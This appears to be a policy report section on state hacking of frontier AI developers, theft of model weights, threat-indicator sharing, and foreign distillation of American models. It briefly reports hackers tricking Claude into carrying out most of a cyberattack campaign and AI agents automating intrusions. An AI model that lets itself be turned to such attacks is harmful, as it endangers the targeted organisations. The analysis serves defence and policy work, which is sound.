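Many news stories about AI and Chinese hacking describe hackers using AI models rather than attacking the companies that develop them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers tricked the model into doing most of the work and did not need to break into Anthropic. Counting such cases as attacks on developers would make the record of those attacks look several times longer than it is.

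The two can overlap, however. When OpenAI examined the servers behind the 2024 phishing emails, it found ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure. The group had been using ChatGPT to research software flaws, debug code and get help exploiting a car manufacturer's systems while it was trying to infect OpenAI's employees. A defense contractor almost never gets to watch its attacker work this way, so a developer could give the government indicators from accounts on its own service that no contractor could supply.

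### Sponsors, goals and patience

All four defense campaigns had a state behind them, as far as investigators could tell. The publicly known attackers of AI developers are a suspected China-based group, a hacker thought to be acting alone, some unknown data-center attackers and a set of companies. A company that distills a rival's model wants to sell a better product, even if its government also gains. Defense espionage had commercial motives too, since Su hoped to sell aircraft data, but the air force's hackers stole that data. A commercial rival can do much of the copying of an AI model itself.

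The two sets of targets may grow more alike as developers take on government work. CSIS notes that Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. When commercial AI and weapons research share a site, an intruder looking for one may come across the other. Foreign military services therefore have a reason to take an interest in AI companies, which they might otherwise leave to economic spies. CSIS adds that stronger defenses at the laboratories would encourage attackers to try the laboratories' partners instead, just as hackers have long gone after the small suppliers of large defense contractors.

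State attackers usually aim to copy information from AI developers, and almost all the contractor cases involve theft too. Fears about attacks on AI developers go furthest beyond the evidence when it comes to sabotage. Security professionals interviewed by Harris and Harris thought it a real possibility that China would watch an American lab approach a breakthrough, steal what it needed and then quietly disrupt the lab's work. So far the only public evidence for this is the failed data-center attack, which is known only at second hand. American agencies have documented Chinese preparations for sabotage elsewhere. In 2024, for example, they said that a group called Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of energy, water and transport operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

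If sabotage becomes a goal, the contractor model will fit less well. Gladstone's sources described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months or more. A list of malicious domains can't stop someone who damages a critical component or tampers with it before delivery.

The patience of attackers on defense firms and on frontier AI developers can't be compared directly, because there is no published figure for how long any intruder stayed inside a frontier developer. Stolen weights lose value within a year or so, which favors a quick theft over APT1's long stays. But an intruder who remains can take each new model as it appears, along with the methods that produced it, and may learn more from a year of researchers' messages than from any single file.

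The attackers' methods look more similar. APT1 and the group that wrote to OpenAI's staff both used a zip file with a decoy inside and relied on an employee opening it. Attackers also reach large targets through suppliers and service providers. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a Chinese group that has used stolen API keys (the codes that let one program use another's services) and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. AI developers run their models in other companies' data centers, so this route is at least as open to their attackers as it was to those who stole weapons data.

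At least one Chinese hacking group, Silk Typhoon, appears to target both defense contractors and technology companies. Microsoft first described the group in 2021, under the name Hafnium, and listed defense contractors among its targets, along with law firms and disease researchers. Analysts generally treat it as the same group that CrowdStrike calls Murky Panda, or a closely related one, and CrowdStrike lists Murky Panda among the Chinese groups attacking technology companies.

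### Whether one attacker hits many firms the same way

The value of a shared warning depends on both how many victims an attacker has and whether it reuses servers and tools. Suppose each victim independently has a one in ten chance of noticing the intruder in time to warn the others. If the attacker uses the same servers against 141 victims, as many as Mandiant counted for APT1, an alarm is almost certain and up to 140 others may benefit. With only six victims, the chance of an alarm is about 47%. With two, it is 19%, and at most one other company can benefit.

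The defense industry has thousands of companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body, has six members, and a few other companies build models at or near the frontier. The Forum already runs a private channel for its members to share threat information, its director, Chris Meserole, said at the hearing where Joyce testified. If frontier developers could learn only from attacks on one another, they would gain far less from sharing than contractors do.

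AI developers can also learn from an attacker's other victims, whatever their industry. Before the group behind the phishing emails turned to OpenAI, its known targets were political organizations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Somebody outside OpenAI recognized the group's activity and passed on a tip, and OpenAI then used the group's infrastructure to find the linked ChatGPT accounts. Sharing should work this way, and it did so here without a defense contract or a classified network. This also makes the strongest documented case for government help look a bit weaker, since the tip came from a private source. NSA would have to offer something that such sources can't.

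Some campaigns against technology companies do resemble those against defense firms. CrowdStrike says that Murky Panda's password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts, affected more than 340 US-based organizations. A developer warned early of such a campaign can reset weak passwords and look for the same pattern of failed logins. CrowdStrike also reports that North Korean hackers tampered with Axios, a JavaScript component downloaded 100 million times a week. Such an attack gives every victim the same malicious file, so everyone can check for it using the file's fingerprint.

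But technology firms also face attackers who avoid reusing infrastructure. In September 2025, Mandiant described a campaign against American law firms and technology companies by hackers it linked to China. They used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and went undetected for an average of 393 days, slightly longer than APT1's average. Mandiant had not seen them use the same control domain against two victims. A company that searched its logs for a domain found at another victim would have found nothing and might have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

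Mandiant advised defenders to look for the hackers' behavior instead, such as installing their program on network appliances that can't run ordinary security software. Behavior is harder to change than a domain, but it takes more work to use as an indicator. A computer can block a domain automatically, but a person has to decide whether an unusual connection from a VPN gateway is an intrusion or an administrator doing legitimate work. The leading developers can afford staff to do that, unlike many small contractors. Developers may therefore benefit less than contractors from long lists of addresses and more from a detailed description of how a particular group works.

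AI could lead attackers to reuse more or less across targets. Joyce told Congress about a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against technology firms in Asia, with the agents switching between attack tools on their own. In December 2026 US officials said they suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into several federal agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The tool can automate attacks on many organizations, so patterns in its activity might become recognizable across all of them. Automation should also make it easier to set up fresh servers and rewrite malware for every target, which would make lists of old indicators go out of date even faster.

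A government determined to steal one developer's weights has the most reason to build all its tools from scratch, because it needs only one success and every tool it has used before adds a risk of discovery. RAND's top Security Level is meant to defend against this kind of operation. Indicator sharing works better against the same government's routine campaigns, in which a developer is one of many targets.

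### Few attacks, or few that anyone detected and disclosed

The thin record could mean that states have mostly not tried to break in because they have other ways to get what they want. Companies can distill a model through its public service, recruit its researchers and read what developers publish. NSA, CISA and the FBI describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. This is some evidence against the claim that China regularly steals the best American weights, since a company with a stolen copy would have less need to send the original model millions of questions. Theft is still possible, though. An intelligence service might keep the weights for its own use, or the companies might lack enough chips to run them widely.

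One developer seems to have relied on a weaker version of this argument. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) about a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. Harris heard the story through an intermediary, so it may not fully capture the official's reasoning. As reported, that reasoning assumes that a thief would publish the results, but a state that stole a model to help its hackers or to learn where American research was heading would have good reason to keep them secret.

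Some attacks have probably gone undisclosed. The forum intrusion stayed private for more than a year and became public only because people told a newspaper about it. The contractor rules impose no general duty on developers to report a theft of commercial weights, and a company competing for customers and investors has little to gain by disclosing one voluntarily. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said that labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. That is one person's account, but it would help explain why officials know so little.

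Public evidence of attacks on defense firms also took years to appear. APT1 had been active for about seven years when Mandiant exposed it, and Su's group for nearly six when prosecutors charged him. The Russian campaign went on for about two years before a public advisory described it. If hackers broke into a frontier developer in 2024 and the break-in stayed hidden as long as APT1 did, the public would learn of it in 2031. Several years with few public reports are therefore weak evidence that no attacks happened.

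States have probably tried to get into frontier developers more often than the public knows, and some have quite possibly succeeded. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that all the leading labs are compromised. The people making that claim may know more than they can publish, but outsiders can't tell what they know from what they infer.

The kind of help that would be useful depends on which reading is right. If attacks are rare, the developers can probably manage with private warnings like those OpenAI received in 2024. If intruders are already inside and nobody has noticed, the developers have few indicators to share with each other, and even a channel that works well will carry little information. They would then need warnings from NSA's foreign intelligence collection, which private security companies mostly can't match.

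## Which thefts of model weights could contractor-style sharing catch?

A warning from another victim or the government helps a developer only if the thief does something that somebody has already seen. Many ways of stealing weights involve nothing that anyone has seen before. In its 2024 study, RAND listed 38 methods, in nine categories, that could bring an attacker closer to a developer's weights. Most are one step in a theft, such as obtaining a password, and a thief would usually have to combine several. The researchers looked for real cases of each method and concluded that attackers had already used the vast majority somewhere.

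The contractor model offers four technical tools against these methods: threat indicators and three NSA services, which block malicious domains, scan internet-facing systems and run automated penetration tests. RAND did not assess these tools, so the ratings in the table are judgments based on how each tool works. They assume that the developer uses the tool properly and fixes any problems it finds.

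| Kind of attack | Shared indicator | Blocked-domain service | Scan of internet-facing systems | Government penetration test | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code through a software flaw | A little | A little | Much | Much | Scans and tests find flaws that someone has reported, but not new ones |
| Using stolen or guessed credentials | Much | A little | A little | Much | Hackers try the same tricks on many companies, and a test shows how far one password reaches |
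| Breaking the access control system itself | A little | Not at all | A little | A little | The intruder looks like a legitimate user |
| Going around the main defenses, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights | Not at all | Not at all | Much | Much | The weak point is the developer's own mistake, so no other victim can warn of it |
| Attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software | A little | A little | A little | A little | The tools suit the ordinary software around a model and do nothing about distillation |
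| Reaching isolated networks, eavesdropping, or picking up signals from equipment | A little | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Spies can do most of this without using the company's internet connection |
| Physical entry | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Guards and locks matter here |
| Tampering with suppliers' software, equipment or services | Much | A little | A little | A little | Many customers receive the same tampered item, so one discovery helps them all |
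| Human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or planting staff | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | The insider uses access that the company granted |

None of the four tools would help against physical entry or human intelligence, which account for 12 of RAND's 38 methods. That doesn't mean a third of thefts would happen this way, because the researchers did not estimate how often a thief would choose each method. But thieves can choose their method, so bribing an engineer becomes more attractive when a developer's network is hard to break into. RAND warns that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

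The tools also fit best where experts already understand the threat. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about how feasible ordinary hacking is through software flaws, credentials or access controls, but they disagreed widely about physical entry, supply chains, human intelligence and the more exotic ways of reaching data. Most agreed that nobody could be confident about AI-specific attacks. Few companies have suffered such attacks, so there are few indicators to share, and the developers probably know more about these attacks than NSA does.

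### Scans and tests that developers can buy

Only two of the table's seven "Much" ratings are for shared indicators. The other five are for scans and penetration tests, which look for a company's own weak points and need no secret intelligence. A small machine shop may not be able to afford them, so NSA's free versions are valuable to it. A frontier AI developer can buy them from commercial firms, and should have done so already. RAND's benchmark for SL2 includes outside security reviews. Its benchmark for SL3 adds continuous penetration testing and an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the company's designs and code, and instructions to test for insiders.

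NSA describes its test as rapid and machine-driven, which makes it narrower than such a team's work. Software can try thousands of known weaknesses overnight, but it is less likely to find a spare copy of the weights that a research group keeps on a server everyone else has forgotten. The joint red-team exercises in Trump's memorandum could add more, particularly if the government's testers imitated the methods of a specific foreign service. Commercial testers can imitate those methods only as far as they are public.

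The blocked-domain service may add almost nothing on the servers that hold the weights. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting from 2025, describes a rule OpenAI adopted to protect its weights, under which nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. Such a rule would already block any domain on NSA's list that the developer had not approved. The service is more useful on employees' laptops, because staff need the open web and phishing often starts there.

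### Why indicators go out of date

How long an indicator stays useful depends mainly on how much trouble the attacker must take to do things differently next time.

Network addresses are the easiest to change, because a hacker can rent another server in minutes. A domain costs a few dollars to replace. A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code. Rewriting a whole hacking tool takes longer. Habits of work are the hardest to change. A group that has trained its staff to hide on one type of machine and move through networks in a certain order has to retrain them, and they will probably make more mistakes while they learn.

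An out-of-date indicator can also do some harm. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so one that belonged to a spy in March may belong to a bakery's website in June. A security team that still blocks the address cuts off an innocent business, and one that still searches for it wastes time on false alarms. The longest-lasting indicators, though, are the most sensitive to share. If NSA learned about a group's habits by reading the group's messages, a detailed description of those habits could reveal that NSA had access to the messages.

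Some attacks begin with no indicator. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker and other defenders don't yet know about, so defenders have nothing to search for and no patch to install. Even security specialists fall victim to such attacks. RAND's examples include the spyware that attackers put on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security company.

Sharing can still hurt an attacker that holds a zero-day. RAND explains that a state can use a flaw in a popular product many times at little extra cost, but that each use risks exposing it. When one victim finds and reports the attack, the maker can fix the product, and the attacker loses the flaw everywhere. This protects whoever would have been attacked later, so an AI developer that is the first or only target gains nothing from the exchange.

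The problem with known flaws is their number. RAND counted nearly 30,000 critical vulnerabilities reported over a decade, or about eight a day. A crowdsourced database listed at least 186 vulnerabilities discovered in 2022 that hackers had used in real attacks, and rated 47 of those as highly valuable to attackers. The government can therefore often help most by saying which flaws hackers are using now. CISA has published such a list since 2021, and anyone can read it without a defense contract.

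Tampered components start out like zero-days, since the malicious version arrives as a normal update from a trusted supplier. But once someone discovers it, its fingerprint stays useful for months, because the attacker can change the next version but not the copies customers have already installed.

AI may make even attackers' habits easier to change. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers who used its models to attack more targets, faster and with fewer resources. If an AI agent does most of the hacking, a group may be able to change its method by changing the agent's instructions. The evidence comes from people Anthropic caught misusing its own models, so it may not represent the most careful state services, which could run models that no American company can observe.

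### What the odds look like

For a shared indicator to stop a state attacker from breaking into a developer, four steps have to succeed. The probabilities below are invented, since nobody has published real ones, and each assumes that the steps above it succeeded.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The attacker reuses a server, tool or habit from an earlier operation | 0.5 |
| Somebody has seen it and reported it | 0.5 |
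| The warning reaches the developer in time | 0.6 |
| The developer acts on it | 0.8 |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.12, so the warning stops the attempt 12% of the time. None of the steps looks hopeless on its own, but the attempt gets through if any one of them fails.

Now suppose there are ten independent attempts. The chance of missing all of them is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28%, so the developer has about a 72% chance of catching at least one. The chance of catching all ten is about one in 1.6 billion. On average, the warnings stop 1.2 attempts, and something else has to stop the other 8.8.

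Changing the invented numbers shows where the government could make a difference.

| Invented case | Chance of catching one attempt | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 12% | 72% | About 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Somebody has seen 90% of what attackers reuse | 21.6% | 91% | About 1 in 4.5 million |
| Sharing works perfectly, but attackers reuse things only half the time | 50% | 99.9% | About 1 in 1,000 |
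| The starting numbers, but attackers reuse things only 10% of the time | 2.4% | 22% | Practically zero |

NSA's foreign intelligence could plausibly raise the share of reused servers and tools that someone has already seen, and quicker channels would bring more warnings in time. Even with perfect sharing, though, the developer in this example would catch only half of the attempts, and a careful attacker can push that figure much lower by reusing less.

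The 72% is probably too high because real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half of all attackers always reuse their servers and tools, half never do, and all ten attempts come from one attacker. The warnings would let the developer catch at least one attempt about 94% of the time if that attacker reuses its servers and tools, and never if it doesn't. The average chance is about 47%, although the chance of catching any single attempt is still 12%.

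An attempt that the warnings miss still has to get past the developer's own defenses. If those defenses stop nine attempts in ten, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65% without shared warnings and 60% with them. If the developer instead improved its defenses to stop 99 attempts in 100, the chance would fall to about 10% even without sharing. RAND makes a similar point about its feasibility estimates, which describe a single operation. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a thief eventually succeeds, and one success is enough to steal the weights.

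The warnings are more useful for discovering intrusions. A developer that catches one intrusion can investigate how the hackers got in, search for the same methods elsewhere and perhaps find attempts it missed. Whether this protects the weights depends on how fast the hackers can copy them out. If a limit on outgoing data makes the copying take 93 days, a developer that discovers the theft on day 40 can stop it when the hackers have less than half of the file, which is of little use for running the model. Sharing therefore helps most when developers have already limited how fast data can leave.

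In 2026, Anthropic took far longer to notice unauthorized access to its models than to end it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to the company's models. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, for roughly two weeks. An outside tip exposed them in April, and Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, and there is no sign that a state was involved. A list of malicious domains would not have helped, because the workers had a legitimate reason to use the vendor's platform, so someone had to tell the company what they were doing.

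### How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights

In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is not meant to stop a leading state's hackers. Reuters said it could not verify the report, according to its account in Daily Sabah. The rating estimates how well the companies would resist an attack and is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model.

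Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes one critic on the record, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In her view, doing better would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. She also wanted the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

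Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at NSA before becoming deputy national security adviser, put more of the burden on the companies, saying they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The contractor model combines the help Rosen asked for with the duties Neuberger asked for, but Trump's memorandum offers developers only the help.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in its reply, as reported in newmoney's Greek account of the *Financial Times* article. Anthropic said it had worked very hard to protect its models and had invested more in recent months. It called protection against state hackers a national security matter that needs lasting cooperation between industry and governments. OpenAI said that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defense, including its own most advanced AI systems.

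Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its risk report of 14 August. According to a detailed reading on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's current protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. These protections, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on its own scale, don't cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who string together newly discovered software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer currently protects its weights against those attackers. Its admission about its own protections is reliable, but it has less insight into its competitors and an obvious reason to prefer that nobody else is ahead.

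Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence (Anthropic, 2026). Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic did write the standard to hold against state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Hackers reuse servers and tools in those campaigns, so shared indicators would mostly strengthen a defense that the company already claims to have, and would help least against the attacks that it says it cannot stop.

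ai.rud.is counts ten controls in Anthropic's list of protections for its weights, and nine of them work without any knowledge of who the attacker is. These include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, hardware security keys, a rule that only approved programs may run, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. The exception is central monitoring for unusual activity, where analysts could search for traces that another victim had reported. When Anthropic published the list, it blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

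Developers can also generate their own warnings. In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to install honeypots, decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch, including fake model weights. RAND's benchmark for SL3 also includes honeypots. A decoy's alarm doesn't depend on an earlier victim, so it can reveal an attacker who reuses nothing from previous attacks. It also gives the developer a new indicator that it could choose to share.

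A developer that took on all of a contractor's duties would not get much further up the scale. RAND's benchmark for SL3 has several dozen items, and meeting NIST SP 800-171, the standard required of contractors, is only one of them. Another concerns future compliance with the strictest level of the Pentagon's certification scheme. The steps from there to SL4 are mostly changes to how a company stores and uses its weights. They include isolated storage, hardware-enforced limits on output and four independent layers of security. Threat indicators provide none of these, although government engineers with experience of isolated networks could help design them. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

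The levels are rough guides. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. Attackers are also changing. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's September threat report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. If that is even partly right, a defense that would have stopped most criminals in 2024 will stop fewer now. States keep their other advantages, such as agents who can recruit an employee and teams that can spend a year preparing to attack one company.

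Anthropic expects the pressure on its weights to increase. Its risk report, as ai.rud.is describes it, gives several reasons. One is that the company keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. Another is that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic checks customers more carefully and makes it harder to copy its models' abilities through distillation.

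## Does sharing help against distillation of AI models by foreign companies?

A company can distill a model without getting past the controls that guard its weights, because it trains on outputs that the developer's own servers send it. The company is a customer, though it often hides its identity.

### How a customer copies a model

A distiller sends a set of tasks, such as hard programming problems, to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies. Staff or software remove the bad replies, and the distiller trains its own model, the student, to imitate the rest. Replies that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop, and a record of it lets a smaller model imitate the result without repeating the original training.

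The set of replies used for distillation can be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and using those to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They didn't need to query o1 again after collecting the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this attracts Chinese teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query, in a report carried by The Standard (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

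Distillation can preserve chosen skills in a cheaper system but can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times' version of the Reuters report. Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much a particular campaign adds. The original model's safeguards generally don't carry over to the distilled model. In testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) warned that when a company publishes a model made this way, criminals and hostile states can use the copied abilities without having to bypass safeguards.

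Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The practice is not illegal in itself, according to The Straits Times. American developers object when a competitor distills their models against their terms of use, often through accounts opened with false details. Evidence of this is harder to share than evidence of hacking, because a malicious program is malicious on any computer, whereas a request for help with code may be innocent from one account and part of a copying campaign from another.

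Defense contractors face nothing quite like distillation. A foreign military can take apart a recovered missile, but the missile's maker sells to governments under export licenses and knows who bought each one, while an AI developer answers questions from millions of strangers. The Pentagon wrote its reporting rules for break-ins, and distillers normally don't break in, so even a developer with a defense contract would probably not have to report a distillation campaign.

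### The accusations, and China's reply

Developers made their first detailed accusations in February 2026. According to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

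In April, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios repeated the accusation in a memo to federal agency heads, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also proposed that government and industry share more information and coordinate their defenses, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry the Chinese companies.

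The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September and named six companies. The agencies said the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024.

| Company | Period | Developers whose models it copied from | Skills it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Reasoning, writing, legal work, agents |
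| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Anthropic, Google | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Coding, agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Reasoning |

The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost because it left out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

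Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The data could have gone into a later version of V3, but then the dates would be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download from OpenAI, so Moonshot had no need to hide its use of that model. The agencies don't explain in either passage how they traced the copying. Several developers had already made the broad accusation from their own records, so it doesn't depend on these entries, but the claims about particular models deserve some caution.

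The agencies said only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* found that restraint notable because the advisory was so specific about technique. The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that Beijing encouraged distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but encouraging the technique falls short of ordering companies to open fraudulent accounts.

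China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. It said that distillation "is a common practice", including among American companies, and accused Washington of double standards, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told American officials that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that architectural changes, not distillation, improved its Kimi K3 model, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The agencies say Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train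 K3. Both accounts could be partly right, because a new architecture and copied data can each improve a model.

### Signs of a hidden distiller

The agencies say distillers hide in two main ways. They buy access through intermediaries, so the developer sees the intermediary's details instead of the distiller's, and they spread their requests over many accounts, providers and cloud services so that no single company sees the whole campaign.

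Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs that the agencies told developers to look for. These include accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately, usage out of proportion to the subscription type, groups of accounts that act in sync, and sudden changes in identifying details.

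The agencies recommended three immediate actions. Developers should watch for such signs and act on them, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful, and share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and companies that resell access to many models.

### Why pooling suits this problem

The accounts in Anthropic's disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer might have that many in a few weeks, so a developer looking at one account at a time would have little reason to suspect it. The developer could catch the campaign only by noticing what thousands of accounts had in common.

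A warning from one developer is likely to help the others. Each of the six firms on the agencies' list copied from at least two American developers, and all six targeted Anthropic. There are few frontier developers, and a distiller has reason to copy from most of them because each model has different strengths. It also keeps coming back, since last year's answers are less useful for catching up with this year's models.

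A hypothetical example shows how much difference sharing information could make. Suppose a million customers use three developers' services, and 100 of them are distillers. Each developer's detection system flags 90% of distillers and mistakenly flags 1% of ordinary customers.

| Customers | Distillers | Ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 |
| Those who set off one developer's alarm | 90 | About 10,000 |
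| Those who set off the alarms of two particular developers | 81 | About 100 |
| Those who set off all three | 73 | About 1 |

A developer working alone would have a list of some 10,000 names, fewer than one in a hundred of them distillers, so it could hardly ban everyone on it. If three developers compared lists, they would be left with 74 names, nearly all of them distillers. The comparison would drop 27 distillers, but the developers could act on the remaining names with some confidence.

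The calculation assumes that the false alarms are independent, but real ones often wouldn't be. A company that runs a customer-service program all night looks suspicious to every developer it buys from. If 1,000 ordinary customers look suspicious to every developer in this way, the final list holds the same 73 distillers and about 1,000 innocent businesses. To separate them, developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as accounts in different names that share payment details.

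Developers also have to recognize when accounts on different services belong to the same customer, which a distiller tries to prevent. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggested sharing network addresses, domains, the intermediaries used, query volumes and the timing of requests. The addresses and domains are easy to replace. Timing and volume are harder to disguise, because a distiller who wants millions of answers has to send a large number of queries, and sending them more slowly delays the data.

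If the 5,000 answers selected by the Shanghai researchers were collected through as many accounts as Anthropic found, fewer than one account in four would need to ask even one question. Sharing can therefore make industrial-scale copying slower and more expensive, but it will probably never catch a careful team that needs only a few thousand good examples.

False alarms matter more if developers follow the advice to secretly alter the answers they give suspected customers. A customer banned by mistake can complain, but one suspected by mistake gets worse answers and has no way of knowing why. The Next Web raised this objection to the advisory. The agencies also advised developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behavior, since testers could otherwise be studying a weakened version. Ordinary customers get no such notice, so a developer that acts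 on a competitor's tip needs some confidence that the tip is right.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

Six companies can already share this sort of information privately. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers information specific to frontier AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides it into three categories:

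- Vulnerabilities, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards or to corrupt its training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Examples include likely attackers, their methods and cyber threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks on its own.

Distillation through fraudulent accounts fits the second category because the distiller uses the model without permission. The agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, says the Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting and warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties.

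The Forum issued a progress update on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities on 16 February 2026, a week before Anthropic published its figures. In June Meserole, who runs the Forum, referred Congress to the update for details of the private channel. His testimony doesn't give the number of warnings members had exchanged or an example of a campaign one member had stopped with another's help. The defense program's record has a similar gap.

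The Forum includes every developer that the six Chinese companies in the advisory allegedly copied from, except xAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot are said to have used xAI's Grok models, while the other four companies allegedly copied only from Forum members. If xAI noticed something that Anthropic had missed, it would have to share it outside the agreement.

Meserole also asked the government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Accounts and their usage are commercially sensitive, and competitors who compare customer lists have more reason to worry about antitrust than machine shops that swap the fingerprint of a malicious file. (Legal protection for sharing comes up again with reporting duties.)

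### Has anyone stopped a campaign?

Some developers report detecting distillation on their own services. According to Lin, Anthropic said in September that it had detected and disrupted campaigns by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. In Lin's account, neither company credits a warning from a competitor or the government.

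Some of the new defenses don't require sharing either. The newsletter *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic limited customers' ability to edit a conversation's history and separated its models more strictly from one another, both to make reasoning harder to extract. Such measures also work against unidentified distillers.

Exposure alone doesn't seem to have stopped Moonshot. Anthropic publicly named the company in February 2026, nearly a year after the Forum's agreement. Yet the agencies say that Moonshot later collected data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. If that is correct, Moonshot either kept its access or regained it within months. The campaigns might have been larger without sharing, but there is no public evidence either way.

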